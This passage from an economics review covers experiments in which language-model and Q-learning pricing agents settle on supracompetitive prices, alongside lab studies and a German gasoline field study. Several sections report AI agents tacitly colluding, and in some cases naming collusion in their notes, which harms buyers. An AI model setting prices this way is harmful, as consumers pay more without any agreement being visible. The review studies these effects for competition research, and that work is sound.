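The evidence of actual punishment is weaker. In later periods with the first prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of about 0.01 in the next period, and the response then shrank by about half each period. If both sellers charge the monopoly price and one undercuts to 1.66 for a single period, it immediately gains 0.075 in profit. By these estimates, the rival's response would cost it only about 0.03 in total, so undercutting would be profitable. Rivals might respond more strongly to a large, sudden cut than to the small changes behind these estimates, but the average response is too mild to deter undercutting.

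Other models' notes do not fit the price-war explanation well either. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, an October 2026 experiment with four sellers, counted terms in the agents' notes. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 percent of their notes and Claude agents in 4 percent, yet prices were much higher in all-Claude markets than in all-DeepSeek ones.

### Patience, information and the number of sellers

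Real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several differences between sellers with a version of DeepSeek-R1 that has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The prompt states each seller's discount factor: 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for one that should consider only current profit. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. There were ten runs for each row of this table:

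| Sellers | Price | Compared with 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | +22% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | +10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | +7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | +21% |
| One patient, one trained Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51* | +2% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58* | +8% |
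| Three patient | 2.00 | +36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | +11% |
| Five patient | 1.51* | +3% |

\* The lowest price in the final period, because prices never came close enough together to end the run.

The last three percentages are too low, because Keppo and colleagues compare every result with the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises. The demand formula gives these benchmarks:

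| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Above competitive price | Share of the gap to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 (lowest) | 15% | 26% |

Even the lowest price among five sellers was therefore 15 percent above the competitive level, not 3 percent. Adding sellers beyond three weakened coordination but did not bring prices close to the competitive level.

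The paper does not explain why prices were higher with three sellers than with two. One reason could be that a third product attracts some buyers who would otherwise buy nothing, which raises the monopoly price from 1.92 to 2.00. That increase of 0.08 is less than half of the 0.20 increase in the price sellers charged, from 1.80 to 2.00. The sellers may also have settled on 2.00 because a round number would be easy to agree on without communicating, but nobody has tested this.

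The results changed considerably when Keppo and colleagues switched to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. At that price each would earn only slightly more than under competition, while buyers would pay 57 percent more. Unequal patience lowered the price to 2.00 and unequal information lowered it to 2.09, both still above the monopoly price. Two impatient sellers charged 1.05, barely above cost.

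An instruction to avoid collusion lowered the prices of two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to 1.04, where they would earn almost nothing, so a firm would be unlikely to keep such a prompt. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level.

### Models from different developers

*Who Leads and Who Collects* gave every seller the same instructions but varied the model. It used inexpensive models from four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. All ran with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 periods, with 20 runs per combination.

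When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 79 percent for Claude, 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for DeepSeek and −15 percent for GPT. The GPT sellers' average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, so their negative profit gain does not reflect hard competition. Their average price also never settled. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition.

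The paper then compared each mixed market with the average of the corresponding single-model markets:

| Sellers in the market | Profit gain | Average of the single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 32% |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
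| One of each | 2% | 40% |

The profit gain was 31 percent across the mixed markets and 40 percent across the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less profitable, and that result depends on the statistical test. The differences between the single-model markets are better established.

Opening prices help explain the pattern. Gemini sellers always started at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. They lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped changing them, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle high. After that, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 percent. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less and had a profit gain of 87 percent, compared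 with 59 percent for the Gemini sellers. Prices stayed high even though undercutting was profitable and rivals seldom punished it.

### What the agent sees

The same model can also set very different prices depending on how a firm connects it to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the standard market, running each version of the agent five times. A version similar to Fish and colleagues' agent priced near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and so did replacing the period-by-period history with a summary.

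One version of the agent combined both changes and chose probabilities for 21 prices once every 50 periods, instead of a single price each time. Two such agents ended up only 13 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Choosing probabilities made no difference when the agent saw the full history and its rival's prices.

A firm pays for every request to a language model, so one with many cheap products may prefer to consult the model only occasionally and draw prices from its answer in between. In these tests, agents that did this competed when they faced each other.

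Firms also had a reason to adopt the language-model agents that was unrelated to high prices. In a market where all buyers choose the cheapest seller, an agent that updated every 25 periods earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit against standard learning programs, mainly by undercutting them while they were still exploring.

Combinations of different agents could still keep prices high. In one run, an agent that saw the full history competed with one that saw only summaries, and each could see the other's prices. Together they earned 98 percent of the monopoly profit. But when Bichler and colleagues put three agents of these two types in one market, prices fell to about the competitive level. Each result comes from a single run, so they don't establish how often such outcomes occur.

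### Why the studies disagree about diversity

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers tend to break up collusion, while the experiments with several developers' models found no general effect. The results disagree partly because the studies make different comparisons. Keppo and colleagues compare a mixed pair with two patient sellers, the pair that colluded best. But the average price for their patient and impatient pairs is 1.64, and the mixed pair charged 1.62. Measured against that average, as in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixing had almost no effect of its own, so prices fell because one seller was impatient.

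The same may be true of information about a rival's past prices. Keppo and colleagues did not test a pair in which neither seller had this information. Bichler and colleagues tested such a pair with a different model and found lower prices, even though the two agents were identical.

The experiments also differ in what counts as diversity. Keppo and colleagues varied one model's instructions and data, and their larger and smaller models are closely related. Models from different developers can start from very different prices even with identical instructions. The stopping rules also differ. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, every run continued to the end because a pilot showed that stopping early would miss more of the later price changes in some markets than in others.

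The result with Q-learning is the least convincing evidence that diversity protects buyers. Exploration faded a thousand times faster than in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, so each Q-learning program tried only about 250 random prices in training, compared with about 250,000. Q-learning programs also stop colluding when they are paired with Q-learning programs they had not trained against, as Eschenbaum and colleagues showed. The low prices may have little to do with the language model. In a run by Bichler and colleagues, a language model reached the highest possible price within 21 periods against a simple rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a period without one.

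Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithms. The evidence does not yet support such a policy, because some combinations raise prices.

### Which results could carry over

The main advantage of these experiments over those with Q-learning is that the agents settle on prices quickly. A run of 300 periods would take ten months if sellers set one price a day, or less than two weeks if they set one an hour. The all-Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 periods, so a real seller could reach high prices this way soon after installing the software.

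The results' dependence on prompt wording is a more serious problem. A firm's prompt might include stock levels, brand rules and a minimum margin, and none of the prompts in these experiments resembles that. Researchers would need at least a representative sample of the prompts firms use to predict a price level.

The models' training also covers some economics. In the four-seller experiment, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in their notes 21 to 34 percent of the time, although the prompt never did. A model might recognize the simulated market from published papers, in which case its behavior there would be a poor guide to a real shop. But prices were also high in Bichler and colleagues' other market, which had different costs and demand, and this suggests that recognition is not the whole explanation. A general tendency to avoid price wars could well carry over to real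 pricing. Fish and colleagues point out that future models may learn this tendency partly from research and court cases about collusion.

In most of the experiments, the agents get only 20 to 100 periods of history, whereas an established firm may have years of sales records. This difference may matter less than it seems, because shortening the full history did not lower prices in Bichler and colleagues' tests. The form of the history had a much larger effect in those tests.

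Finally, developers replace their models quickly. With the same prompt and market, GPT-4 sellers earned close to the monopoly profit, while GPT-5.2 sellers earned less than half of the possible gain. An estimate for one model may be out of date by the time a competition authority uses it. Replacement could also help researchers. If several sellers rely on the same model, an update might change their prices at the same time, which would be hard to explain by local demand or costs.

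### Language models that set real prices

In Project Vend, the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop. The trial showed that a firm can hand over pricing to a language model, but it involved only one shop, so it can't show how competing agents would respond to each other.

Larger companies have since adopted related tools. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. According to Keppo and colleagues, Delta has said it uses generative AI for part of its domestic ticket pricing. In the experiments, a language model reads competitors' prices and returns a price, but Delta's statement does not show that its system works this way. Xianyu is also a poor match for the simulations, because many second-hand items are one of a kind and two sellers rarely compete over the same product for hundreds of periods.

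Some commercial software is closer to the experimental design. Bichler and colleagues describe AI suppliers' templates for agents that connect to a merchant's stock and pricing systems. These agents can prepare price changes, but a person approves them. An employee who rejects unusual prices could prevent some of the extremes in the simulations, such as sellers stuck at 3.00. The same employee might accept a steady price slightly below a rival's.

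There are no published data on how rivals' prices changed after adoption in any of these examples. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such systems were too new to have produced large-scale public data. The experiments make it plausible that language models could keep real prices high, but the results vary too much with the model and its set-up to show how likely that is.

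## Identifying what a firm has deployed and who can override it

To apply any of these experiments to a particular firm, an investigator has to know what kind of software sets the firm's prices and whether employees can change those prices. Few firms disclose either. In *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) used vendors' advertising to catalogue 185 pricing products from 130 companies. They left out software that firms build for themselves and products that only suggest a price.

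### Five kinds of system

A seller who uses a fixed-rule repricer writes the rule or picks one from a menu. One product, Prisync, lets a seller stay €5 above its cheapest competitor as long as the price covers cost plus €5. Amazon offers its sellers a free repricer. Fixed-rule repricers don't learn, so the Q-learning results don't apply when two of them compete, but they become relevant when one competes with a learning program, as in Xu's experiment.

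Larger retailers often forecast demand and then optimise prices. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes the system at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. Every week, one program forecasts how much of each product will sell in each country at 15 possible discounts. Another program then picks the discounts, between 0 and 70 percent, that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. The process described has no step for punishing a rival. The laboratory results that could apply are those on estimation errors, such as leaving rivals out of a demand estimate. The theory that better forecasts can make undercutting more tempting could also apply.

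Systems that learn from their own price tests come closest to the simulations. According to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, researchers at Alibaba have reported using a form of Q-learning for pricing, and a large Chinese budget hotel group sets discounts with reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. Calzolari and Hanspach list three ways in which such systems differ, and each affects which experiment is relevant:

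- Some weigh future profit, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did, while others consider only current profit, as Asker and colleagues' memoryless programs did.
- Some test prices more than others. Hansen and colleagues' result depends on sellers' tests coinciding.
- Some start with built-in knowledge, for example that demand falls when the price rises. Asker and colleagues' programs priced at or near the competitive level once they had that information.

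Common-vendor pricing concerns who supplies the software, so it can overlap with any of the other kinds. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025) relays Joseph Harrington's argument that a vendor may gain from making its software set less competitive prices, because higher profits for its customers increase demand for the software. Harrington (2024) proposes an economic test for an unlawful agreement between a vendor and the firms that adopt its software. The most relevant experiments are those on price recommendations and those by Eschenbaum and colleagues, in which programs colluded with new partners more easily if firms coordinated the programs' design.

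Fish and colleagues' results could apply to a language-model agent that sees its rivals' past prices and sets its own without approval. They are a weaker guide when an employee reviews each price change.

### What an outsider can see in prices

Each kind of system tends to leave traces, but each trace has other possible causes.

| System | Possible sign in the prices | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
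| Fixed-rule repricer | A constant gap to a rival's price, restored within minutes | A trained program that has stopped learning |
| Forecast and optimiser | Changes on a regular schedule that follow season and stock | A manager's weekly review |
| Learning from price tests | Different prices at different times in the same situation | Unseen changes in cost or stock |
| Common vendor | Competitors' prices change together | Shared costs, or rivals watching each other |
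| Language-model agent | Many round prices, and a shift when the developer replaces the model | Human habit, or a new manager |

A price cycle is weak evidence of what software a seller has deployed, because a learning algorithm and a one-line rule can produce much the same cycle. Klein's Q-learning programs produced Edgeworth cycles of undercutting and sudden increases. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online sellers, describes "resetting" strategies in commercial repricers, which regularly raise the price to try to get competitors to follow.

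Even a perfect record of prices may not be enough to tell whether a program learned its strategy or a person wrote it. The best Q-learning program in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* learned win-stay, lose-shift. In that market, this means charging the monopoly price if everyone charged the monopoly price last time or everyone charged the competitive price, and otherwise charging the competitive price. A manager could have written the same rule. Its origin makes no difference to buyers, but it would matter a great deal to a court looking for intent.

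An investigator also can't tell from prices how a seller has configured its software. One vendor, BQool, lets users choose between maximising turnover and maximising profit per unit. Half the products in Calzolari and Hanspach's sample can target or ignore particular competitors, and 31 percent track rivals' stock. A seller that raises its price because a rival has sold out could appear to be colluding. To check for this explanation, an investigator needs the software settings and the stock data.

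At Zalando, an outsider could partly distinguish managers' discounts from those set by the pricing program. The program sets discounts country by country, whereas managers who override it apply the same discount in every country and can only lower the price.

### How common AI pricing is

Estimates of how common pricing algorithms are vary with what researchers count. Calzolari and Hanspach cite one study that estimated that software set roughly 30 percent of prices on Amazon's US marketplace in 2015, and another suggesting that more than half of sellers on Bol.com, a Dutch marketplace, may use pricing algorithms. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since among products with published fees, the median monthly price for a shop with ten items is €197 for those sold in euros and $75 for those sold in dollars.

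Much of this software may be simple. Vendors advertise 55 percent of the 185 products as using AI and 27 percent as learning by themselves, but Calzolari and Hanspach could not verify these claims. The percentages also count each product once, regardless of how many customers it has, so the share of sellers using self-learning software may differ from 27 percent.

Researchers can also inflate a figure when they repeat it. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* says that two thirds of online sellers use pricing tools, citing the European Commission's 2017 inquiry into e-commerce. The Commission's report gives that share only for retailers that track competitors' prices, who made up "a majority" of all retailers. The share of all retailers could therefore be little more than a third.

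For the whole economy, the best-known evidence comes from job advertisements. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) counts an advertisement as an AI pricing job if it asks for skills such as machine learning and contains the word "pricing". The share of advertised US pricing jobs that met this definition rose from 0.12 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2025. Adams, Fang and colleagues, who developed the method, had put the share at 1.34 percent in early 2024, slightly below its 2021 peak, in *The rise of AI pricing* (2026). If the two series are comparable, more than half of the increase since 2010 came in less than two years.

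Between 2010 and early 2024, AI pricing jobs grew about elevenfold as a share of pricing jobs, partly because conventional pricing jobs declined. All pricing jobs fell from 0.93 to 0.59 percent of advertisements, so AI pricing jobs grew about sevenfold as a share of all jobs advertised.

Job advertisements are a poor guide to how many firms let AI set their prices:

- They miss firms that buy pricing software or reassign existing staff. Small firms are especially likely to buy, so the finding that large firms adopt more may be partly an artefact.
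- Some advertisers price for others. The Kansas City Fed found that the firm posting the most AI pricing jobs was Deloitte, a consultancy. JPMorgan Chase came seventh, and at a bank "pricing" may mean valuing loans or securities.
- An advertisement is not a hire, and firms that struggle to fill a job may post it repeatedly.
- The timing can be off. Uber began to automate its surge pricing around 2012, but its first AI pricing advertisements appeared in 2013.

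None of these figures shows whether *competing* sellers use learning software, which is their biggest limitation for the question of collusion. If 30 percent of sellers used it and adopted it independently, both sellers would have it in only 9 percent of two-seller markets. Adoption probably isn't independent, since rivals face similar costs and meet the same salespeople, but nobody has measured the overlap across the economy.

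### People and trained programs in the same market

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, the economist Tobias Werner tested what happens when only some sellers use a pricing program. The 313 participants took part in markets with two or three sellers of an identical product. Sellers could charge any whole number from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 4, bought from the cheapest seller. The study takes 1 as the competitive price, and the monopoly price is 4. The Q-learning programs had trained against each other beforehand and no longer learned.

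| Sellers | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with a pricing program made no statistically significant difference to the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. With three sellers, replacing one person seems to have lowered prices, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.07). The two remaining people had to cooperate with the program at the same time, and they usually failed.

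The human averages cover three games, each played with new partners, and participants learned a good deal as they played. Groups of three people charged 1.57 on average in the first game and 2.40 in the last, when they did about as well as groups of three programs. Experienced managers might therefore gain little from such software in a three-seller market.

Some participants also learned to exploit the program. They undercut it at 3, charged 1 in the next round so that it would return to 4, and then undercut it again. Against one program, this earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 from always charging 4. Against two programs, it earns 180 and 20, an average of 100, which is more than the 80 from always charging 4. An estimated 29 percent of participants used this strategy in both kinds of market.

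For each market size, Werner pitted people against the best program from ten million training runs, judged by how profitable it was and how hard to exploit. With two sellers, only 5 percent of programs from all the runs learned the same strategy. A firm without an accurate simulation of its own market could not select a program this way.

### When people choose whether to delegate

Participants in Werner's experiment had no say in who used a program. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let some participants choose whether to use the same program in the two-seller market. They assigned 100 participants to each of three groups, and everyone played five games. Participants in the first group set their own prices. Those in the second could let the program set all their prices for a whole game. Those in the third could receive the program's price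 as a recommendation and change it in any round. Participants knew that the program aimed to maximise their long-run profit, and they had practised against it.

Between 45 and 86 percent of people adopted the program, depending on the group and the game. Adoption was higher among those who could override it, but fell over time in both groups.

| Group | Average market price, first game | Average market price, last game |
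|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Could delegate fully | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Could receive recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 |

When both sellers delegated fully, the price was always 4, but after the first game both did so in only about a quarter of markets in that group. In the more common case of one person against one program, the person repeatedly undercut the program in 44 of 127 markets, as many people did in Werner's experiment. The seller who had delegated earned 21 per round in those 44 markets, compared with 90 in the other 83. Delegating was still more profitable on average, whatever the rival did, though participants who had lost badly to an undercutter may not have thought so.

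The undercutters also gave up profit. Normann and colleagues think these participants cared more about beating their opponent than about earning money. A manager whose bonus depends on market share might undercut a rival in the same way, but one who is accountable for profit might not.

Recommendations worked poorly because participants only partly followed them. Participants followed a recommendation to charge 4 between 50 and 79 percent of the time, depending on the game. After an undercut, the program recommended 1 until both sellers had charged it. Participants often charged more, perhaps to get prices up again, but this prolonged the punishment. When both sellers in a pair had adopted the program, each earned 69 per round, compared with 120 when both had delegated fully.

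These results don't show that pricing software makes markets competitive. The people who set their own prices reached 3.12 by the last game, so they were colluding quite successfully without the software. In a market where managers compete hard, a collusive program would disrupt less human collusion and have more room to raise prices.

### Two rules for recommending prices

Hunold and Werner studied price recommendations from a common source. Their 162 participants, 54 in each of three groups, acted as sellers in markets with three sellers, 30 simulated buyers and prices from 1 to 10. In two groups, all sellers in a market saw the same recommended price before each round, starting at 10, the monopoly price. One of these groups had a harsh rule, under which the recommended price fell to 1 for three rounds if any seller departed from 10. The other had a soft rule, under which the next recommendation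 was the lowest price from the previous round if sellers' prices differed. The recommendation returned to 10 once all three prices matched.

The soft rule is weak because undercutting remains profitable. At a price of 10, each seller earns 100. A seller who undercuts at 9 earns 270, and if everyone then follows the recommendation to charge 9, each earns 90. The undercutter has gained 170 and lost 10. Under the harsh rule, the same seller loses 90 in each of the next three rounds, which outweighs the gain at the experiment's discount factor of 0.95.

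| | No recommendation | Harsh rule | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median price | 4.42 | 4.71 | 2.77 |
| Lowest average in any group of markets | 2.62 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| Highest average in any group of markets | 4.94 | 7.96 | 3.50 |
| Variance | 0.65 | 4.85 | 0.34 |

The soft rule lowered prices because sellers kept undercutting and the recommended prices fell in response. The harsh rule did not significantly change the average price, but it made outcomes vary widely. It lowered prices where participants were reluctant to punish unfair behaviour, as measured by a questionnaire. Each column is based on only six independent groups, so the extremes are rough estimates. Even so, an authority that looked only at a vendor's average effect across many local markets could miss serious harm in some of them.

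Participants responded only partly to the recommendations. Raising the recommended price by 1 raised the price they charged by 0.22 to 0.57, depending on the rule. Recommendations can therefore influence sellers' prices even when sellers reject many of them.

### Override in real firms

In these experiments, people often declined to adopt a pricing program or overrode it, whereas simulations assume that every seller adopts one and follows it. Whether managers in real firms interfere as much depends on the system. Calzolari and Hanspach's sample contains only software that can change prices without approval, so sellers influence prices mainly through settings such as a minimum price. At Zalando, managers overrode about 7 percent of daily prices, but those prices accounted for 15 percent of revenue, so the overrides were concentrated on products that sold well.

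Huelden and colleagues report two experiments in which Zalando blocked such overrides. In one, with 32,000 products, it blocked only the overrides that its software predicted would do badly, and profits rose. In the other, with 650,000 products, blocking all overrides reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. Managers clearly had some information that the software lacked. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, reports a similar finding at an aluminium retailer. Showing salespeople a model's price while letting them decide raised profit on those quotes by 11 percent, but the salespeople did better than the model on unusual orders.

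Overrides can also change what a program learns. The consultancy Charles River Associates points out that a learning program updates its recommendations using the sales made after a manager sets a price. The program might therefore never learn that high prices are profitable if a manager keeps matching a rival's discounts, or that undercutting is profitable if a manager rejects every price cut.

Field researchers who know only that a seller bought pricing software average over all these cases. If the simulations are right, prices should rise more where managers seldom override the software.

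## Measuring the effect in retail gasoline

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied gasoline stations in Germany in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the best-known field study of pricing software. Trade publications suggest that AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' prices.

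German data suit this approach well because stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. The reports go to a government unit, which passes the prices on to websites and apps. Rival stations and their software can see them too. The study covers about 14,600 stations from 2016 to 2018.

### Inferring who adopted

Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the research team, describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for structural breaks, meaning lasting changes in a station's behaviour, in four markers:

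- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it responded when a rival changed its price
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

For each marker, a statistical test compares the station's behaviour before and after every possible week. The week with the highest test statistic becomes the candidate break. A break in one marker could have many causes, such as a new manager, so the team counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers had candidate breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

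The clustering of breaks in one summer is better evidence of adoption than two breaks occurring close together at a single station. Every marker's statistic peaks in some week. If those weeks fell at random over 130 weeks, two of the four would be within four weeks of each other at about 30 percent of stations. Ignoring weak breaks lowers that share, but some of the stations classified as adopters probably qualified by chance. Chance breaks would be spread over the whole period, though, so the summer cluster suggests a common cause.

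### What the brand instrument does

Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, an owner whose main rival is about to close might buy the software and raise prices in the same month. In a simple comparison, the whole increase would appear to be an effect of the software.

To avoid this, the team used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a station adopts the software but has no other connection to its margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. Brands have previously helped their stations pay for new technology, such as electronic payment, so a high share suggests that headquarters supported the software.

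Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of one brand's stations adopt and 10 percent of another's, and that margins rise by 0.65 cents per litre more at the first brand. The method attributes this difference to the extra 50 percentage points of adoption, so the estimated effect of adopting is 0.65 / 0.5 = 1.3 cents per litre. The estimate doesn't depend on which of the first brand's stations adopted, so the closure of one station's rival no longer distorts it.

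The estimate is wrong if something else raised margins at the brand with more adopters. If a new loyalty scheme accounted for 0.25 of the 0.65 cents, the true effect of the software would be 0.8 cents. The estimate is also wrong if adoption was measured incorrectly. If the break test missed a third of the adopters at both brands, the true gap in adoption would be 75 points and the effect about 0.87 cents.

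In a December 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues also used local broadband quality as an instrument, because most pricing software needs a fast connection. The estimated effects were similar, though somewhat larger. This check is useful because a brand's loyalty scheme should have little to do with local broadband.

### Margins with and without competitors

On average, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, although software that only forecast demand or tracked costs better should have helped those stations as much as any other. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that increase at almost 40 percent compared with markets where no station adopted.

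Friberg's (2024) review for the Swedish Competition Authority, *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, puts the increase at 3.1 cents per litre, or 36 percent. This implies a margin of about 8.6 cents before adoption, so the average effect of 15 percent is about 1.3 cents.

Three drafts from 2020 gave different figures:

| Version | Average rise in margins | Rise where all stations adopted |
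|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, July 2020 | 12% | nearly 30% |
| Assad and colleagues, September 2020 | 9% | 28% |
| Assad and colleagues, December 2020 | 9% | 38% |
| Assad and colleagues, published 2024 | 15% | almost 40% |

People still quote the 28 percent figure, and MSI's (2024) notice for a talk by Ershov gives 30 percent. The methods changed between versions. The December 2020 draft used three markers instead of four, counted about 30 percent of stations as adopters and treated each postcode as a market, whereas the published version uses driving times to define markets. So the estimates depend a good deal on which stations count as adopters and which as competitors, but in all four versions margins rose most where all stations adopted.

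The largest estimate may come from a small number of markets. According to Friberg, the study classifies 526 stations as having no local competitor, 1,578 as having one and 2,637 as having two. That makes about 790 markets with two stations and 880 with three. If each station had a 20 percent chance of adopting, independently of its rivals, all the stations would have adopted in only about 40 of these markets. Adoption probably clustered somewhat, which would raise that number. At the same 20 percent rate, only about 105 stations without competitors would have adopted, so the study could have missed a modest effect among them.

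The pattern fits the simulations' prediction that prices rise mainly once all competitors use the software. In the standard simulated market, a profit-gain index of 0.85 corresponds to a margin of 0.77 instead of 0.47, an increase of 63 percent. The size of the German increase is harder to compare, because the simulated increase starts from the competitive price and the German one may not. Germany made stations report their prices partly because of concern about tacit collusion.

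### Faster matching and slow gains

Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, they became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did (within five minutes, according to Friberg), but no more likely to follow a price increase.

Responding faster to rivals' price cuts could raise prices by making those cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 300 litres an hour at a margin of 9 cents a litre, earning €27 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent and sells 390 litres an hour, it earns €31.20 an hour until its rival matches the cut. Both then sell 300 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents, earning €24 an hour, until they return to the old price eight hours after the first cut. Over those eight hours, the cut earns the first station an extra €4.80 if the rival takes four hours to match it, but costs the station €23.40 if the rival takes five minutes.

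Matching price cuts protects high prices only if both stations can respond quickly. If only one has fast software, it can still profit by undercutting its slower rival. A simple rule of matching every cut could therefore explain why margins rose only where all stations adopted the software, even if no program learned to collude. The December 2020 draft cites a theoretical model by the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which algorithms can raise prices without collusion.

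Ordinary competitors also match price cuts. The German finding is about how often stations respond immediately to a cut, not how far they lower their own price, so it doesn't show whether they are matching the cut or punishing it.

The finding is also partly circular. Some stations count as adopters because they had begun to respond faster, which is one of the four markers of adoption. However, this would not explain why only the response to price cuts changed.

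The delay before margins rose is better evidence of learning. In the December 2020 draft, margins began to rise about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. In the published version, as Friberg describes it, they rise gradually and take more than a year to reach their full level. Assad and colleagues argue in the draft that software would need time to learn not to compete, but would have raised margins straight away if it were simply unable to compete well.

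Most adoption dates are in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so an increase that began a year after adoption would be visible for only about six months. The gradual rise could also come from errors in the adoption dates. If margins jumped in each market but the dates were wrong by different amounts, the average across markets would climb slowly.

### Too few price changes for Q-learning

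A station that changes its price ten times a day makes about 3,650 changes a year. At that rate, the Q-learning programs described earlier would need at least 110 years to settle, and Frick's actor-critic programs would need about 14 years. Programs using proximal policy optimization would need about 16 months, which fits the German timing. But in Frick's simulations, these programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, while the German stations became more likely to match price cuts.

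Commercial software does not have to learn from scratch at each station. According to Clark and Ershov, developers say that their programs first train on past prices, sales and costs. A vendor could also pool data across stations. If 1,000 stations each changed prices ten times a day, they would supply 3.65 million observations a year, from which a program could learn how drivers and rival stations usually respond to a price change. None of the simulations reproduces this kind of training, so the German delay neither confirms nor contradicts their learning times.

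The program may also have learned something simpler than a reward-punishment scheme. Assad and colleagues suggest in the draft that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows. A program can learn this just by detecting that its own price cuts no longer bring in extra customers.

The software may not have learned at all. Friberg points out that the German stations may mostly have used fixed rules, although the study calls the software AI. Harrington says that many German stations adopted software from one company, A2i Systems. In *How A2i PriceCast Turns Fuel Pricing Into a Learning Machine*, A2i says that its software learns from past sales and makes recommendations to a client's pricing team. This marketing material does not show how German stations set up the product. It also differs from Clark and Ershov's report that most adopters let their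 software run without human intervention.

The researchers could not see which product a station used, so they could not tell whether margins rose because rivals had the same vendor or because they all had fast software. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of gasoline pricing software to find out.

### A change at headquarters

A new pricing policy at a brand's headquarters could produce much of the same evidence as the adoption of algorithmic pricing. *Coordination and price leadership in an unregulated environment* (Tveito, 2019) reports that large chains in Norway control prices even at stations owned by local dealers. If German brands have similar control, a decision to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals would cause breaks at many of a brand's stations at once. The break test would classify those stations as adopters, and the brand's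 high share of adopters would then seem to confirm the classification.

The comparison between markets does not fully rule this out. Suppose two brands each adopted a national policy in 2017 of not undercutting the other. Margins would rise in towns where those brands were the only competitors, and the study would classify these as markets where all stations adopted algorithmic pricing. Stations without competitors would see no change because they had no one to undercut. The broadband results count against this explanation, because the effect of a national policy should not depend on the quality of a local internet connection.

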